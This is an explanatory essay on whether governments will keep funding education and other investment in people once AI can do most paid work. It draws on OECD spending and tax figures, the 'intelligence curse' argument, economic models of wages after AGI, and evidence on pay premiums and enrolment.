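# Whether states keep investing in human capital when AI can substitute for human labour

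## What states spend on people, and the claim that AI removes the reason

Human capital is the knowledge, skill and health that make a person more productive. The word "capital" fits because the costs come early, in teachers' salaries, vaccinations and years out of work, and the returns arrive over decades. For most people, the state pays a large share of these costs. It also benefits later, by taxing what they earn and calling on them to serve in wartime. Governments have therefore had self-interested reasons to educate children, but those reasons may no longer hold if AI comes to do most of the work that people now do.

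Arguments about AI often conflate two kinds of public spending on people. Investing in citizens means spending to raise what people can do, through schooling, training and child health. Supporting citizens means spending that maintains people whatever they produce, as pensions do, or as a basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) would. A health budget can include both, since a measles vaccine for a two-year-old is mostly investment and a new hip for a woman of 85 is support. A state could in principle drop either kind and keep the other. It could pay every adult a comfortable income and close the universities, or train millions of engineers and leave old people to depend on their families.

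### What governments spend now

Rich countries spend much more on support than on investment. In 2023 governments in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, spent an average of 43.1% of GDP, about half of it on social protection and health, according to the OECD's *Overview, key findings and strategic directions* (2026). Old-age pensions alone take about 8.8% of GDP. Public health spending takes 8.4% according to the same overview, but around 7% according to the OECD's *Health and long-term care*. Education gets less than either, at 4.9% of GDP in 2023, or 11.4% of government spending, according to the OECD's *Education*. Programmes for older people and survivors, including long-term care, take about 21% of government spending, according to the OECD's *Old-age pensions*.

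Spending on support has also grown faster than spending on education. Across 17 countries with long records, public social spending rose from 7.9% of GDP in 1960 to 17.9% in 2000, according to the OECD's *Social spending*. Since 2007 social protection and health have each gained another 1.7 points of GDP, while education has been flat or slightly down. Pension spending will probably keep rising, and the OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* puts it at 10.0% of GDP by 2050. A narrower measure of education spending, which leaves out non-formal learning, fell from 4.4% of GDP in 2015 to 4.2% in 2023, as the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 reported in *Cât cheltuiește România pentru educația unui elev* (2026). This fall doesn't mean that governments have given up on schools, because there are fewer schoolchildren and spending per pupil below university level rose by 13.5% on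 average between 2015 and 2022.

Economic return can explain only part of this spending. A pension for someone who has permanently stopped working brings the treasury very little back, yet states spend nearly twice as much on pensions as on education. The promise of a pension does give people some reason to keep working and contributing until they retire, but that can't explain most of the spending. So if AI removes the economic return on people, the 4.9% spent on education is the most directly exposed. What happens to pensions depends on where the money comes from by then and how much power citizens still have.

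### Interests that happened to line up

Rudolf Laine, who wrote the 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse* with Luke Drago, starts from a historical question: why have states come to care so much more about their people over the past few centuries? Laine gives three reasons. Moral ideas changed after the Enlightenment, towards liberalism and the individual. Societies became rich enough to help, where a serious effort for the poor would have bankrupted most pre-industrial ones. And states acquired incentives to want free, prosperous and educated citizens. AI should strengthen the reason from wealth, and its effect on morals is hard to call. Laine's worry is about the incentives, and the argument goes roughly like this:

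1. Under feudalism a state won by keeping an extractive upper class on top of a mass of illiterate peasants and spending much of the proceeds on wars with its neighbours.
2. Industrialisation changed which states win. A strong state now needs efficient markets, schools that turn out skilled workers, and a middle class prosperous enough to buy things. It gains from talent whatever class the talent comes from, and from enough freedom for science and the arts to do well.
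3. Competition pushes states this way whether or not their rulers like it. Laine's example is the Chinese Communist Party, which wants efficient markets and educated, rich citizens, and has some reason to tolerate freedoms for the sake of Chinese science and start-ups.
4. For the industrial period, then, the things that made a state strong were to an unusual degree the things its people wanted.
5. Labour-replacing AI is AI, with robots where needed, that does nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. Once it exists, data centres can stand in for workers almost anywhere, and a state that wants to stay ahead of its rivals does better to spend on AI than on people.

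Laine doesn't expect an exact return to feudalism, because a lord needed his peasants alive and working. With labour-replacing AI, most people would be irrelevant to the state's strength and would have little to bargain with. Today a strike in an important sector, or a threat of mutiny in part of the army, forces a government to pay attention. Citizens can also truthfully promise that a country which invests in them will be stronger a decade later, but that would no longer be true if AI ran the economy and the armed forces.

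Laine does not predict poverty, and thinks governments could afford a basic income out of AI wealth. Support might also get cheaper. Health care costs so much partly because it needs so many staff. Employment in health and social work grew by 30% across OECD countries between 2013 and 2023, twice as fast as in the economy as a whole, according to the OECD. AI that could do the work of nurses and carers would make people both cheaper to look after and less worth training. Laine worries that a state would then be generous only out of goodwill, or because its voters could still insist. Laine considers democracy the best reason for hope, but adds that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. If states compete for long enough, the less scrupulous ones might drive down what the humane ones can afford to spend.

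States may keep investing in people even if AI removes one of their three reasons for doing so. Rich states with liberal values might go on educating people because they can afford to and think it right. Laine's conclusion holds in full only if rivalry between states is fierce enough that they lose out by doing this.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine generalised the worry into what they call the "intelligence curse", in which powerful actors lose their incentive to invest in people once they have labour-replacing AI. The name adapts the "resource curse", the hypothesis that resource wealth tends to harm a country's growth, institutions or treatment of its people. Drago and Laine define powerful actors as states, corporations and bureaucracies with the resources to shape the world. They think such actors care about ordinary people because people bring a return, usually as taxes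 or profits, and because people affect who stays in power, by voting or by making credible threats against a regime.

The premises are that AI will resemble coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, that it takes immense capital to build, and that whoever lives off the income from it won't need people for revenue. Another premise is that a few players will control it: the labs, the states where they are based, and the companies that supply the chips, robots and electricity. If all of these premises hold, schools will stop paying for themselves, as will much else that governments provide to make workers productive.

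Drago and Laine have a good answer to the common objection that some jobs, usually teaching, will stay human because we want a human to do them. They reply that parents may well prefer a human teacher, but somebody has to fund the school, and the parents' preference doesn't give the state an economic reason to do it. (It may give the state a political reason, if the parents vote.) Drago and Laine also expect the curse to be stronger than in the oil states, since AI keeps improving, doesn't run out, and can replace people in the army and the civil service too.

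In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect states to have an incentive to slash not only school budgets but public funding in general, including the welfare state. If investing in people brings no return, a state loses its reason to fund schooling that it provides for the sake of that return. It would still have reason to fund pensions, and schooling that voters demand for its own sake, unless people also lost their political power. Drago and Laine argue that this could happen in autocracies, where advanced AI could let states spot nearly every serious threat and cheap autonomous drones could make an uprising hopeless. They are less gloomy about democracies. They point to Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil and escaped the resource curse by governing well, but they warn that few other countries could copy it.

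### Carvalho's version

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, independently reached a similar conclusion. His paper *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) argues that financial capital, human capital and labour have depended on one another throughout history. A nation's output, inventions and military power grew with the size, health and skill of its population, so its elites had a material interest in public schooling, health care and tolerable relations with workers. Even a feudal lord, who specialised in violence and couldn't grow his own food, needed a steward, a clerk, a butcher, a blacksmith and many others to run his estate, and custom bound him to them. AI and humanoid robots together could end this dependence for the first time. Elites would then have an incentive to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and no incentive to back a basic income.

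Earlier machines such as the power loom did not remove states' reason to invest in people. They took over heavy manual work, which humans were never especially good at, and the workers they displaced could move up into jobs that required thinking. Carvalho suspects that if machines take over the thinking as well, there may be few jobs left for displaced workers to move up into.

Drago and Laine's comparison with oil relies on a few players controlling AI. Carvalho holds that the mutual dependence could break even if capable AI were so cheap that small organisations and individuals ran their own. That seems right, given his premises, because an owner of capital who can get cheap AI from anyone still doesn't need workers. But Carvalho is much more guarded about how likely any of this is. He calls it a tail risk and says that AI may well turn out like earlier waves of automation.

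Carvalho also says that the advanced economies built their welfare states, in which he includes public education, to stave off socialist revolution. If fear of revolt was part of why states funded schools, they wouldn't stop until that fear had gone, even if AI made people useless at work. Carvalho recognises this, and argues that AI surveillance would suppress dissent while limitless virtual worlds kept the population distracted. This forecast is separate from the one that AI will do people's jobs, and more speculative.

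### The case that rivalry keeps the schools open

The opposing view accepts Laine's history but draws the opposite conclusion. Since industrialisation, states that developed their people have pulled ahead of states that didn't, and on this view AI won't remove that pressure. *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, a May 2026 editorial in The Economist, points out that technological progress has never reduced the overall demand for human labour in modern times. If AI becomes as good and as cheap as its makers hope, every serious state will have it, so having it will give none of them an edge. The edge will go to the state whose people are best at deciding what to build, noticing when the machines have gone wrong, and doing the things nobody has yet thought to automate. People also need food and care whether or not they are educated, and a state that has to support 60 million people will get more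 out of them if they are capable. States that neglect their people are therefore less efficient and lose to their rivals.

Governments now act as if they believed something like this. The OECD's *Education financing* lists economic growth and productivity first among the reasons countries invest in education, followed by personal development and lower inequality. When the OECD surveyed 39 governments between late 2025 and spring 2026, about a quarter planned to spend more on education, and many of those gave long-term growth as the reason. Around 60% were also looking for savings in the same budget. This is weak evidence about a world with labour-replacing AI, since these governments are budgeting for economies in which people still do most of the work.

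Both camps think that competition disciplines states, but they disagree about what it would reward. An educated person will presumably always be more useful than an uneducated one, but national strength justifies school spending only if the last million spent on teaching adds more strength than the same million spent on chips and power stations. Teaching could meet that condition for a very long time if people and AI are complements, meaning that more AI raises the need for skilled people. If they are close substitutes, so that more AI lowers that need, teaching stops meeting the condition once AI is cheap enough. The rivalry that led states to build schools then gives them a reason to spend less on them.

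AI has not yet come close to fully replacing human labour. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and businesses are paying heavily for them. The Economist said in a May editorial that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was on course for $50 billion in annualised revenue by the end of June. Yet employment in rich countries was close to its all-time high that month, and labour-market data showed no evidence that AI was destroying many jobs. Openings for graduates, especially programmers, were scarce, which may or may not have been because of AI. The Economist expects markets to keep finding uses for people, though with no guarantee about the pay, and considers it possible but distant that humans will lose their economic role as horses did. AI is improving fast enough that figures from May deserve only limited trust. Still,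 Laine, Drago and Carvalho all base their arguments on an assumption about what AI will become.

If the premise comes true, a state's reasons for spending on people needn't all fail at once, because they depend on different things. One reason is the return on schooling, and a closely related one is the revenue that working citizens bring in. Military strength has also depended on people, as has economic strength against rival states. Businesses need customers, so citizens may matter for what they buy even when nobody needs their work. Voters and protesters also put political pressure on the state. Some of these have given states a reason to educate people, and others only a reason to keep them fed and reasonably content.

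## The return on schooling when AI can do the work

The fiscal return on a year of schooling is the extra tax that the state later collects because of that year, set against what the year cost. It depends heavily on the skill premium, which is the extra pay that a given amount of education brings. For a career of *T* years it comes to

$$\text{fiscal return}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\text{tax rate}\times\text{skill premium}_t\times\text{wage}_t}{(1+r)^t}-\text{cost}$$

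where *r* is the discount rate, which makes a dollar of tax in thirty years count for less than a dollar today. AI could change every term except perhaps the discount rate. The premium matters most here, since a state that taxes wages at 30% still gets nothing from schooling if educated people earn no more than anyone else.

### What a school year earns the treasury

Suppose a year of school costs the state $12,000 and raises a wage of $50,000 by 9%, or $4,500 a year. With a tax rate of 30%, the state collects $1,350 of that each year. Discounted at 3%, this revenue is worth about $31,200 over a 40-year career, or $19,200 more than the state spent. The state would break even if the premium were about 3.5% for the whole career, or if the 9% premium lasted about 10.5 years and then disappeared.

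The numbers in this example are illustrative but realistic. Rich countries spend an average of $11,900 a year on each primary pupil, $13,300 on each secondary pupil and $20,500 on each university student, according to the OECD. The OECD's *Public returns from education*, which uses 2018 data, puts the average net gain to government at $127,000 from a man's degree and $60,600 from a woman's. The gain from finishing upper secondary school is $44,600 for a man and $13,700 for a woman. The example leaves out the tax students would have paid if they had worked instead, which is a significant omission for twenty-year-olds but not for six-year-olds.

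Economists disagree most about the premium. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos (2026), in *Causal returns to education*, pooled 145 studies from 54 countries and found an average gain of about 10% in pay per year of schooling. Clark and Nielsen (2026), in *The returns to education*, surveyed 79 estimates, most of them from changes in the school-leaving age, and found an average of 8.2%. But they think journals have left many studies that found no gain or a loss unpublished, and after correcting for this they put the true figure at 0–3%. At 3% the state in the example would collect $10,400 and lose money on school even without AI. Crawfurd (2026), in *The Returns to Education*, reran their data with the standard corrections for publication bias, and every method gave around 5–6%. Crawfurd also showed by simulation that Clark and Nielsen's procedure understates the return when it is positive. That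 makes 5–6% the more believable range, and at that premium the state would collect between $17,300 and $20,800. So schooling probably pays for itself today, but by a smaller margin than in the example.

The example also assumes that work begins as soon as the year of schooling ends, which fits only the last year of school. A child who starts school at six in 2026 won't earn anything until about 2038. Twelve more years of discounting reduce the $31,200 to about $21,900, and the 9% premium would have to last until about 2054 to cover the cost of that first year.

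Expectations about AI can therefore weaken the fiscal case for schools well before AI replaces any workers. Suppose a finance ministry thinks there is a 5% chance each year that AI will permanently eliminate the premium. The last year of school would still bring in about $15,400 in expected tax, more than it costs, but the first year of primary school would bring in only about $5,800. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the first year, because children can't reach the last year without it. Still, a government that cared only about tax would lose interest in schooling young children before it lost interest in schooling older ones.

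### Restrepo's model of pay after AI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what people would earn in an economy where AI can do everything. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any kind of work with a finite amount of compute, the computing power on which it runs. Restrepo also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. Compute here stands for a bundle of inputs that includes energy, and AI does physical jobs by running machines. AI can also do jobs that seem to need a human touch, such as therapy, by using enough extra compute to make up for whatever the machine lacks.

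The total amount of each kind of work done is then human labour plus machine labour, where machine labour is the compute spent on that work divided by the compute needed to match one person. People and compute can therefore substitute for each other in every job, at a rate that differs by job.

Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an endlessly rising price for it. Likely examples are food, energy, logistics, science and national security. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can grow without limit while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays moderate. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and, probably, academic economics as examples.

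AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. If only humans grew food while AI multiplied everything else, food would become so scarce and expensive by comparison that moving some compute into farming would be profitable. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because it never becomes valuable enough to justify the compute.

Production then changes from multiplicative to additive. In a made-up economy, for example, output needs two kinds of work and equals the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. Compute does one kind and 100 people do the other.

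- With 100 units of compute, output is 100, and one more worker would add about 0.5.
- With 10,000 units, output is 1,000, and one more worker would add about 5. Compute and people multiply each other's value, so a hundredfold rise in compute has made each worker ten times more valuable.
- Now let AI do the human job too, with one unit of compute matching one worker. The economy spreads its 10,100 units of people and compute evenly over the two kinds of work, and output jumps to 5,050. One more worker is again worth 0.5, however much compute there is.

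Workers' pay took half of output in the first two cases and takes 1% in the last. Restrepo proves a general version of this. Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, output approaches

$$Y = A\left(Q+\sum_s c_s H_s\right)+N$$

where *Q* is the stock of compute, *H* the number of people with skill *s*, *c* the compute needed to replace one of them in the work where they save the most of it, and *A* the output that a unit of compute yields. *N* is whatever people produce in supplementary work that AI leaves alone. In a competitive market someone whose work AI also does earns *A* times *c*, the value of the compute they save. Someone in purely human supplementary work earns less than that, or it would pay to automate the job.

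Pay needn't be low after AGI. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before, because a group of workers could always separate from the AI economy and produce as people did before AGI. That proof assumes that only labour and compute are scarce. If AI also competes for land and energy, the separate group might not be able to afford them.

The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, still falls towards zero as compute grows. Restrepo's figures suggest this could take a while. A human brain does an estimated 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers together could do about 10²¹. Eight billion brains therefore have at least 80,000 times the computing capacity of those computers. But AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, in which case the fall would come much sooner.

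### Why a positive wage doesn't mean a positive return

The fiscal return on schooling depends on the pay gap between people with more schooling and people with less. A familiar reply to fears about AI, based on David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, concerns the level of pay instead. Even if AI is better at everything, compute is limited, so it makes sense to use it where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people, who would still have work and wages. Restrepo's model gives the same result. But if every adult earned $60,000 whether or not they had finished school, the country would be richer than in the example above and would lose the full $12,000 on every school year.

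Comparative advantage could even destroy the wage premium from schooling. Suppose an hour of compute can draft 100 contracts or tend 10 gardens, while a trained lawyer can draft one contract or tend one garden in an hour. The AI is better at both, but competition from AI sets the price of tending a garden at ten times that of drafting a contract, so the lawyer earns ten times as much by gardening. The lawyer still has a job at a positive wage, but a neighbour who left school at 16 and can only garden earns the same, so the state will never collect any extra tax from the law degree it paid for.

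In Restrepo's terms, schooling pays only if it moves people into work that takes more compute to replace. Some training might do this. A course that made someone a much better gardener would raise their pay, as would training in any other skill that still takes a lot of compute to automate. But schools and universities mostly teach reading, calculation, analysis and writing, which AI already does cheaply. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) assumes that AI replaces cognitive work more readily than manual work. In its model, cognitive pay falls relative to manual pay until office workers start to consider manual jobs, and the best policy then includes a subsidy for manual work.

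The premium can shrink long before that, even while educated people are doing well. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, treat both schooling and AI as sources of knowledge that people can write down and pass on. When AI adds a lot of this knowledge, an extra year of school contributes a smaller share of the total, so it earns a smaller premium. AI may still make every graduate more productive and better paid, but it does more for people who started with less of this knowledge.

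### While people remain the bottleneck

All this describes where pay ends up once AI can do everything. Until then, some work still needs people. In the hypothetical economy above, people's pay rose tenfold while only they could do their half of the work. If that half requires an education, the return on schooling rises too.

Whether AI raises or lowers the return on schooling depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both cases. If the elasticity is below 1, different kinds of work are complements, human skill limits output, and the return on education rises. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and the premium falls for analysis, writing and programming but rises for social skills, leadership, complex judgement and physical dexterity. A computing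 degree might then lose value while a nursing degree gains value. Nobody has a reliable figure for the elasticity, so the overall effect remains uncertain.

Wages in general may hold up better than this suggests. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Wabenga Yango (2026) modelled AI as a separate kind of capital and found that it raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI passes a threshold well above the standard estimates. But those estimates are for machines that could do only part of what workers do. The elasticity for labour-replacing AI is very high almost by definition, so the estimates are a better guide to the next few years than to the case that worries Drago and Laine.

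Past automation also had mixed effects on the value of expertise. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite 2025 work by Autor and Thompson, who found that automation raised wages in jobs where it took over the simple tasks and lowered them where it took over the expert ones. For example, an accountant's wages would rise if software took over data entry, but fall if it also took over the work that requires judgement.

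Skilled people can also stay useful at tasks where AI is already better, because AI sometimes fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) gives the examples of Google, where AI writes about three-quarters of new code and engineers approve it, and Waymo, whose driverless cars call a remote specialist when they can't interpret the road. In the paper's model, a firm gives up some current output to keep its workers practising, so that they can take over when the AI breaks down. The firm has less reason to do this as AI becomes more reliable. Keeping somebody who can do the job is worthwhile if AI fails at one job in ten, but usually not if it fails at one in ten thousand, unless the failures are disastrous.

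Singh and colleagues point out that a firm can't keep the full benefit of training its workers, since they can take their skills to another employer. A state has less of this problem because it can tax workers wherever in the country they work. So as long as human skills matter as a fallback, a government may have a stronger reason than any single company to maintain them.

The largest pay premiums for skill might also be the shortest-lived. In Restrepo's model, if scarce compute is holding back full automation, AI takes over tasks gradually and pay adjusts smoothly. But if compute is plentiful and know-how is lacking, AI takes over each task as soon as somebody works out how to automate it. Workers with the last skill that AI lacks then earn a large premium, which they lose once AI can do that task too.

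This would favour short courses for adults over long schooling for children. A $12,000 course that raised a $50,000 wage by 30% would pay the state back in under three years. A government could respond to such wage gains by spending heavily on training. It would still be investing in citizens, but those gains would be no reason to fund the twelve or more years of general education that make up most of today's spending.

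### Cheaper teaching, and the risk of teaching the wrong things

AI can also lower the cost of schooling. The break-even premium is proportional to cost, so if AI halved the cost of a school year to $6,000, the state would break even at a premium of only about 1.7%. A state might then keep teaching people even if the skills raised their earnings very little.

The results of AI tutoring are promising but uneven. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson 2025) cites randomised trials in mathematics and English, in both rich and developing countries, in which AI tutors produced gains sometimes equal to one or two years of ordinary schooling. Singh and colleagues describe a trial in which high school students solved more problems while using an AI tutor without safeguards, but scored below classmates who had never used it once it was taken away. In another study, programmers who relied on AI to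 learn a new software library gained little speed and were worse at reading and debugging code by themselves. Skills that disappear when the tutor is removed are no help when AI fails, so they are unlikely to earn much of a premium.

The saving may also be smaller than the gains in learning suggest. Schools look after children while their parents work, so they would still need adults in the building even with better tutoring. Cheap tutoring would also let many more people learn the same skill, which would tend to lower the wage premium for it.

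Peterson mainly worries that AI will steer schools towards the wrong subjects. In Peterson's model, a planner divides a fixed amount of student time between routine cognitive work, such as basic coding, and a skill like negotiation or critical thinking. AI makes the routine skill easier to teach but also lowers its pay. A "naive" planner sees the improvement in teaching and values skills at today's wages, so gives more and more time to coding as AI improves. An "informed" planner foresees the fall in pay and gives coding less time. The two planners start from the same timetable, and the gap between them widens with every advance in AI.

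Peterson adds two ways things could get worse. Children may develop persistence partly by struggling with hard problems, and AI tools reduce the struggle. Planners get no credit for persistence, so schools would do too little to develop it even if they foresaw wages perfectly. AI might also reduce the value of intermediate skills most, while basic coding and real expertise keep some value. A naive planner could then train students to exactly the level that AI replaces.

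The widening gap follows almost directly from the assumptions, especially the assumption that the loss of pay outweighs the improvement in teaching. The question is whether AI is best at teaching the skills it replaces. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would help to teach various skills, and compared their answers for 90 skills with an index of how replaceable each one is. The correlation was moderate, at 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a language model produced the index, so the study compares two sets of opinions, and 20 people is a very small sample. The idea is still plausible, because rule-bound skills with checkable answers are easier for AI both to teach and to perform.

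Peterson's model fixes the total time for learning, so its informed planner can't cut schooling, and the model can't show whether a state would pay for less of it. It does suggest that the measured return on schooling could fall further than it has to. A finance ministry that saw graduates earning little extra might conclude that education no longer pays, when the problem was what schools had chosen to teach.

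### What pay, hiring and enrolment show so far

Some of the most direct evidence on pay premiums comes from Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who used US survey data on about 656,000 workers from 2018 to June 2026. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, such as truck drivers and waiters. Workers in the most exposed occupations earned about 7.5% more for each year of schooling before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and about 6.9% more afterwards. In the least exposed occupations, the premium stayed at about 1.7%. The return to experience rose for people early in their careers and fell for people with 25 years of experience, perhaps because some of what older workers know applies to the old way of doing the job.

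If the 9% premium in the example fell by the same proportion, the state would collect about $28,900 per school year instead of $31,200. That is still more than twice the cost, and the premium would remain well above the 3.5% at which the state breaks even.

The timing suggests AI is the cause. The premium in exposed jobs showed no separate trend before the release, and a test that moved the break to the start of the pandemic found no effect. But other explanations are possible. Young workers have fared worse in the most exposed occupations since 2022, and if employers now hire only the strongest of them, the pay of those who remain may be a poor measure of the return on schooling. The method also compares people within the same occupation, so it misses the earnings people gain when education gets them into better occupations.

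Levy Yeyati and colleagues discuss a 2026 paper by Absawy that used the same survey but found a rising education premium. They suspect the results differ because of how the Census Bureau records very high earnings. In April 2023 the Bureau changed its method, which raised the recorded pay of top earners, most of whom work in exposed occupations. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and ruled out an effect on average earnings of more than 1%. This is consistent with a smaller premium, since pay can shift between groups without changing the average.

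Which skills people have may matter more than how long they studied. *Augmented Human Capital* (2026), which uses Colombia as its example, argues that pay will diverge among equally educated workers in the same sector, depending on how much of their job is routine thinking. About half of Colombia's workers hold informal jobs, where they are unlikely to share in the gains from AI. States also have trouble taxing informal earnings, so their fiscal return on schooling can be poor even where education raises pay.

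Graduates in rich countries still earn far more than other people. In 2024, full-time workers with a degree earned on average 54% more than those who had stopped at upper secondary school, and the gap was 38% among 25- to 34-year-olds, according to OECD figures that the Swedish news site Dagens PS reported in *Högskolan ger unga svenskar 12 procent högre lön* (2026). In Sweden, a young person with a bachelor's degree earns only 7% more than one without, or little more than 2% for each of three years. The gap is roughly twice as large across the whole working-age population, but still well below the OECD average. The OECD attributes this to Sweden's even distribution of pay. Sweden funds its universities anyway, so states evidently have other reasons to educate people, such as forming loyal or obedient citizens. Some of what a Swedish graduate adds may also reach the treasury through company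 profits.

Unemployment among young graduates across the OECD fell from 7% in 2015 to 5% in 2025, as Digi24 reported in *Aproape un sfert dintre tinerii români nu lucrează* (2026), so graduate hiring shows no general collapse. Computing graduates have fared worse. In 2024, unemployment among recent US graduates was 7% in computer science and 7.8% in computer engineering, about three points above the overall US rate, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026). Improved AI coding tools may have contributed, but technology firms were also laying people off for other reasons, and graduates who can't find a first job in one field may well do better later in another.

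Students have reacted strongly. In autumn 2026 enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year US colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Rembert's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports two-year falls of 18.4% among undergraduates and 27.1% among graduate students. Health programmes at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%, which would fit students expecting AI to replace programmers before nurses. Engineering fits that explanation less well, because it also grew by more than 6% even though plenty of engineering is analysis that AI can do.

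AI isn't the only cause of the decline. When it began in 2025, Matthew Holsapple, who directs research at the Clearinghouse, also mentioned technology layoffs and a fall in foreign students, in KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026). New foreign enrolment in the US dropped by 17% that autumn as the government tightened its visa policy. The preliminary figures for 2026 don't separate foreign students from American ones, and they cover only 46% of the institutions that report to the Clearinghouse.

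Enrolment reflects what students expect to earn, and students can be wrong. It is an even weaker guide to what governments will do. Young Americans have mostly changed subjects rather than staying out of college, and total enrolment in autumn 2026 was 0.2% higher than a year before. Some may also be moving to shorter courses, as short job-related credentials at community colleges rose by 28% in 2025. A student who switches from computing to nursing still needs a teacher and a classroom, often paid for partly with public money.

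## Public revenue when wages are no longer the main tax base

The extra tax that graduates pay is a small part of what rich states collect from people's work. Tax revenue in OECD countries averaged 34.1% of GDP in 2024, the highest level on record, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). In 2023, the latest year with final figures, 49% of tax revenue came from personal income tax and social security contributions, which workers and employers pay mostly on wages.

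| Share of tax revenue, 2023 (%) | OECD average | United States | Germany | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7 | 40.0 | 26.4 | 23.0 |
| Social security contributions | 25.5 | 23.5 | 38.4 | 22.2 |
| Value added tax (VAT) | 20.5 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 17.8 |
| Other consumption taxes | 10.8 | 16.6 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 28.8 |
| Property and other taxes | 7.7 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

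Some income tax comes from pensions, business income, dividends and rent. When the OECD (2025) broke down income tax revenue by source in 29 countries, wages were the largest source in every one and supplied 60–80% of it in about half of them. Capital income supplied less than 5% in ten countries. Taxes on employees' pay therefore bring in something like two-fifths of all tax revenue. States depend on wages for more than that, because people also pay much of their consumption tax out of wages.

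Governments raised effective tax rates on labour in 2024 to meet spending pressures, according to the OECD (2025). Over a longer period, however, tax revenue has shifted slowly away from wages. Between 2011 and 2023 the share of income tax that came from wages fell in most of the 29 countries studied, and corporate tax worldwide grew from 12.4% of tax revenue in 2000 to 17.8% in the latest figures, as Fair Tax Mark's *Corporate income tax contribution across the world is the highest this century* reports. Most of this shift came before AI could do much paid work. The intelligence curse has not begun by the test Drago and Laine suggest in *The Intelligence Curse*, which is that a typical state's revenue comes to look more like that of Norway, which gets about 30% from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%.

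### If the labour share falls

Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. A 30% tax on labour income raises 18 and a 15% tax on capital income raises 6, so revenue is 24% of income. If the labour share then falls to 20%, the same rates raise 6 from labour and 12 from capital, and revenue drops to 18%. To get back to 24%, the state has to raise its tax on capital to 22.5%.

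That rate isn't extreme, and the state might not even need it, because AI that replaced so much labour would presumably also make the country richer. If income grew by a third while the labour share fell, the old rates would raise as much money as before, and if income tripled, they would raise more than twice as much. The state would also have to spend more on supporting people who had lost their wages, but in principle it could afford to keep its schools and pensions.

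When wages shrink as a tax base, a state has less money to spend and less financial reason to spend it on raising what its people can earn. A higher tax on capital can restore the budget, but it does not restore that incentive. In the example, wages supply 75% of the state's revenue at the start and 25% after it raises the tax on capital. A school programme that raised everyone's pay by 10% would at first bring in another 1.8, or 7.5% of the budget. After the tax change, it would bring in 0.6, or 2.5%.

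However, a smaller labour share doesn't by itself make schooling a bad investment. If the country's income had tripled, a 20% share would still give workers 60, and the school programme would again bring in 1.8. But as the share falls, the state loses a smaller part of its revenue if it neglects its workers, so they can command less of its attention.

### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a Brookings Institution working paper, gives the fullest account of what a state could tax instead of wages. It divides the arrival of labour-replacing AI into two stages. In the first, people do little paid work but still consume most of what the economy makes. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output for purposes that involve no human consumption.

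| | Tax on wages | Tax on consumption | Tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main | Supporting | Supporting |
| Stage 1 | Irrelevant | Main | Supporting |
| Stage 2 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main |

Wage taxes fail in Stage 1 however high the state sets them. In the paper's model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

$$\frac{s}{1+\varepsilon s}$$

where *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people's hours of work respond to take-home pay. If *ε* is 0.5, a labour share of 60% allows a maximum of 46% of output. With a labour share of 20% the maximum is 18%, and to reach it the state would have to take 91% of every wage. As the labour share approaches zero, so does the revenue.

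A consumption tax can replace taxes on wages because people pay it whatever the source of their money. A permanent 25% tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20% tax on all wages plus a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth, since in both cases $100 buys $80 worth of goods. When wages disappear, the part equivalent to a levy on wealth still raises revenue. A tax on the ordinary return to capital would reach the same owners, but it would discourage investment by penalising people who save now to spend later. To raise all of today's US tax revenue from consumption, the government would need a rate of about 37.5%.

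Korinek and Lockwood accept that consumption taxes have limits, because sellers evade them and people can avoid them by making things at home. If those limits bind and wealth is very unequal, some tax on ordinary capital income becomes worthwhile even in Stage 1. They also favour heavier taxes on rents, which are returns above what it takes to make an investment happen, such as an AI firm's monopoly profits or income from land.

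Carvalho objects that a consumption tax won't raise much if mass unemployment leaves most people with little to spend. Paying them a basic income doesn't solve this, because the tax they pay when they spend it only returns some of the state's own money. Net revenue has to come from what capital owners spend, and very rich owners spend only a small part of what they receive.

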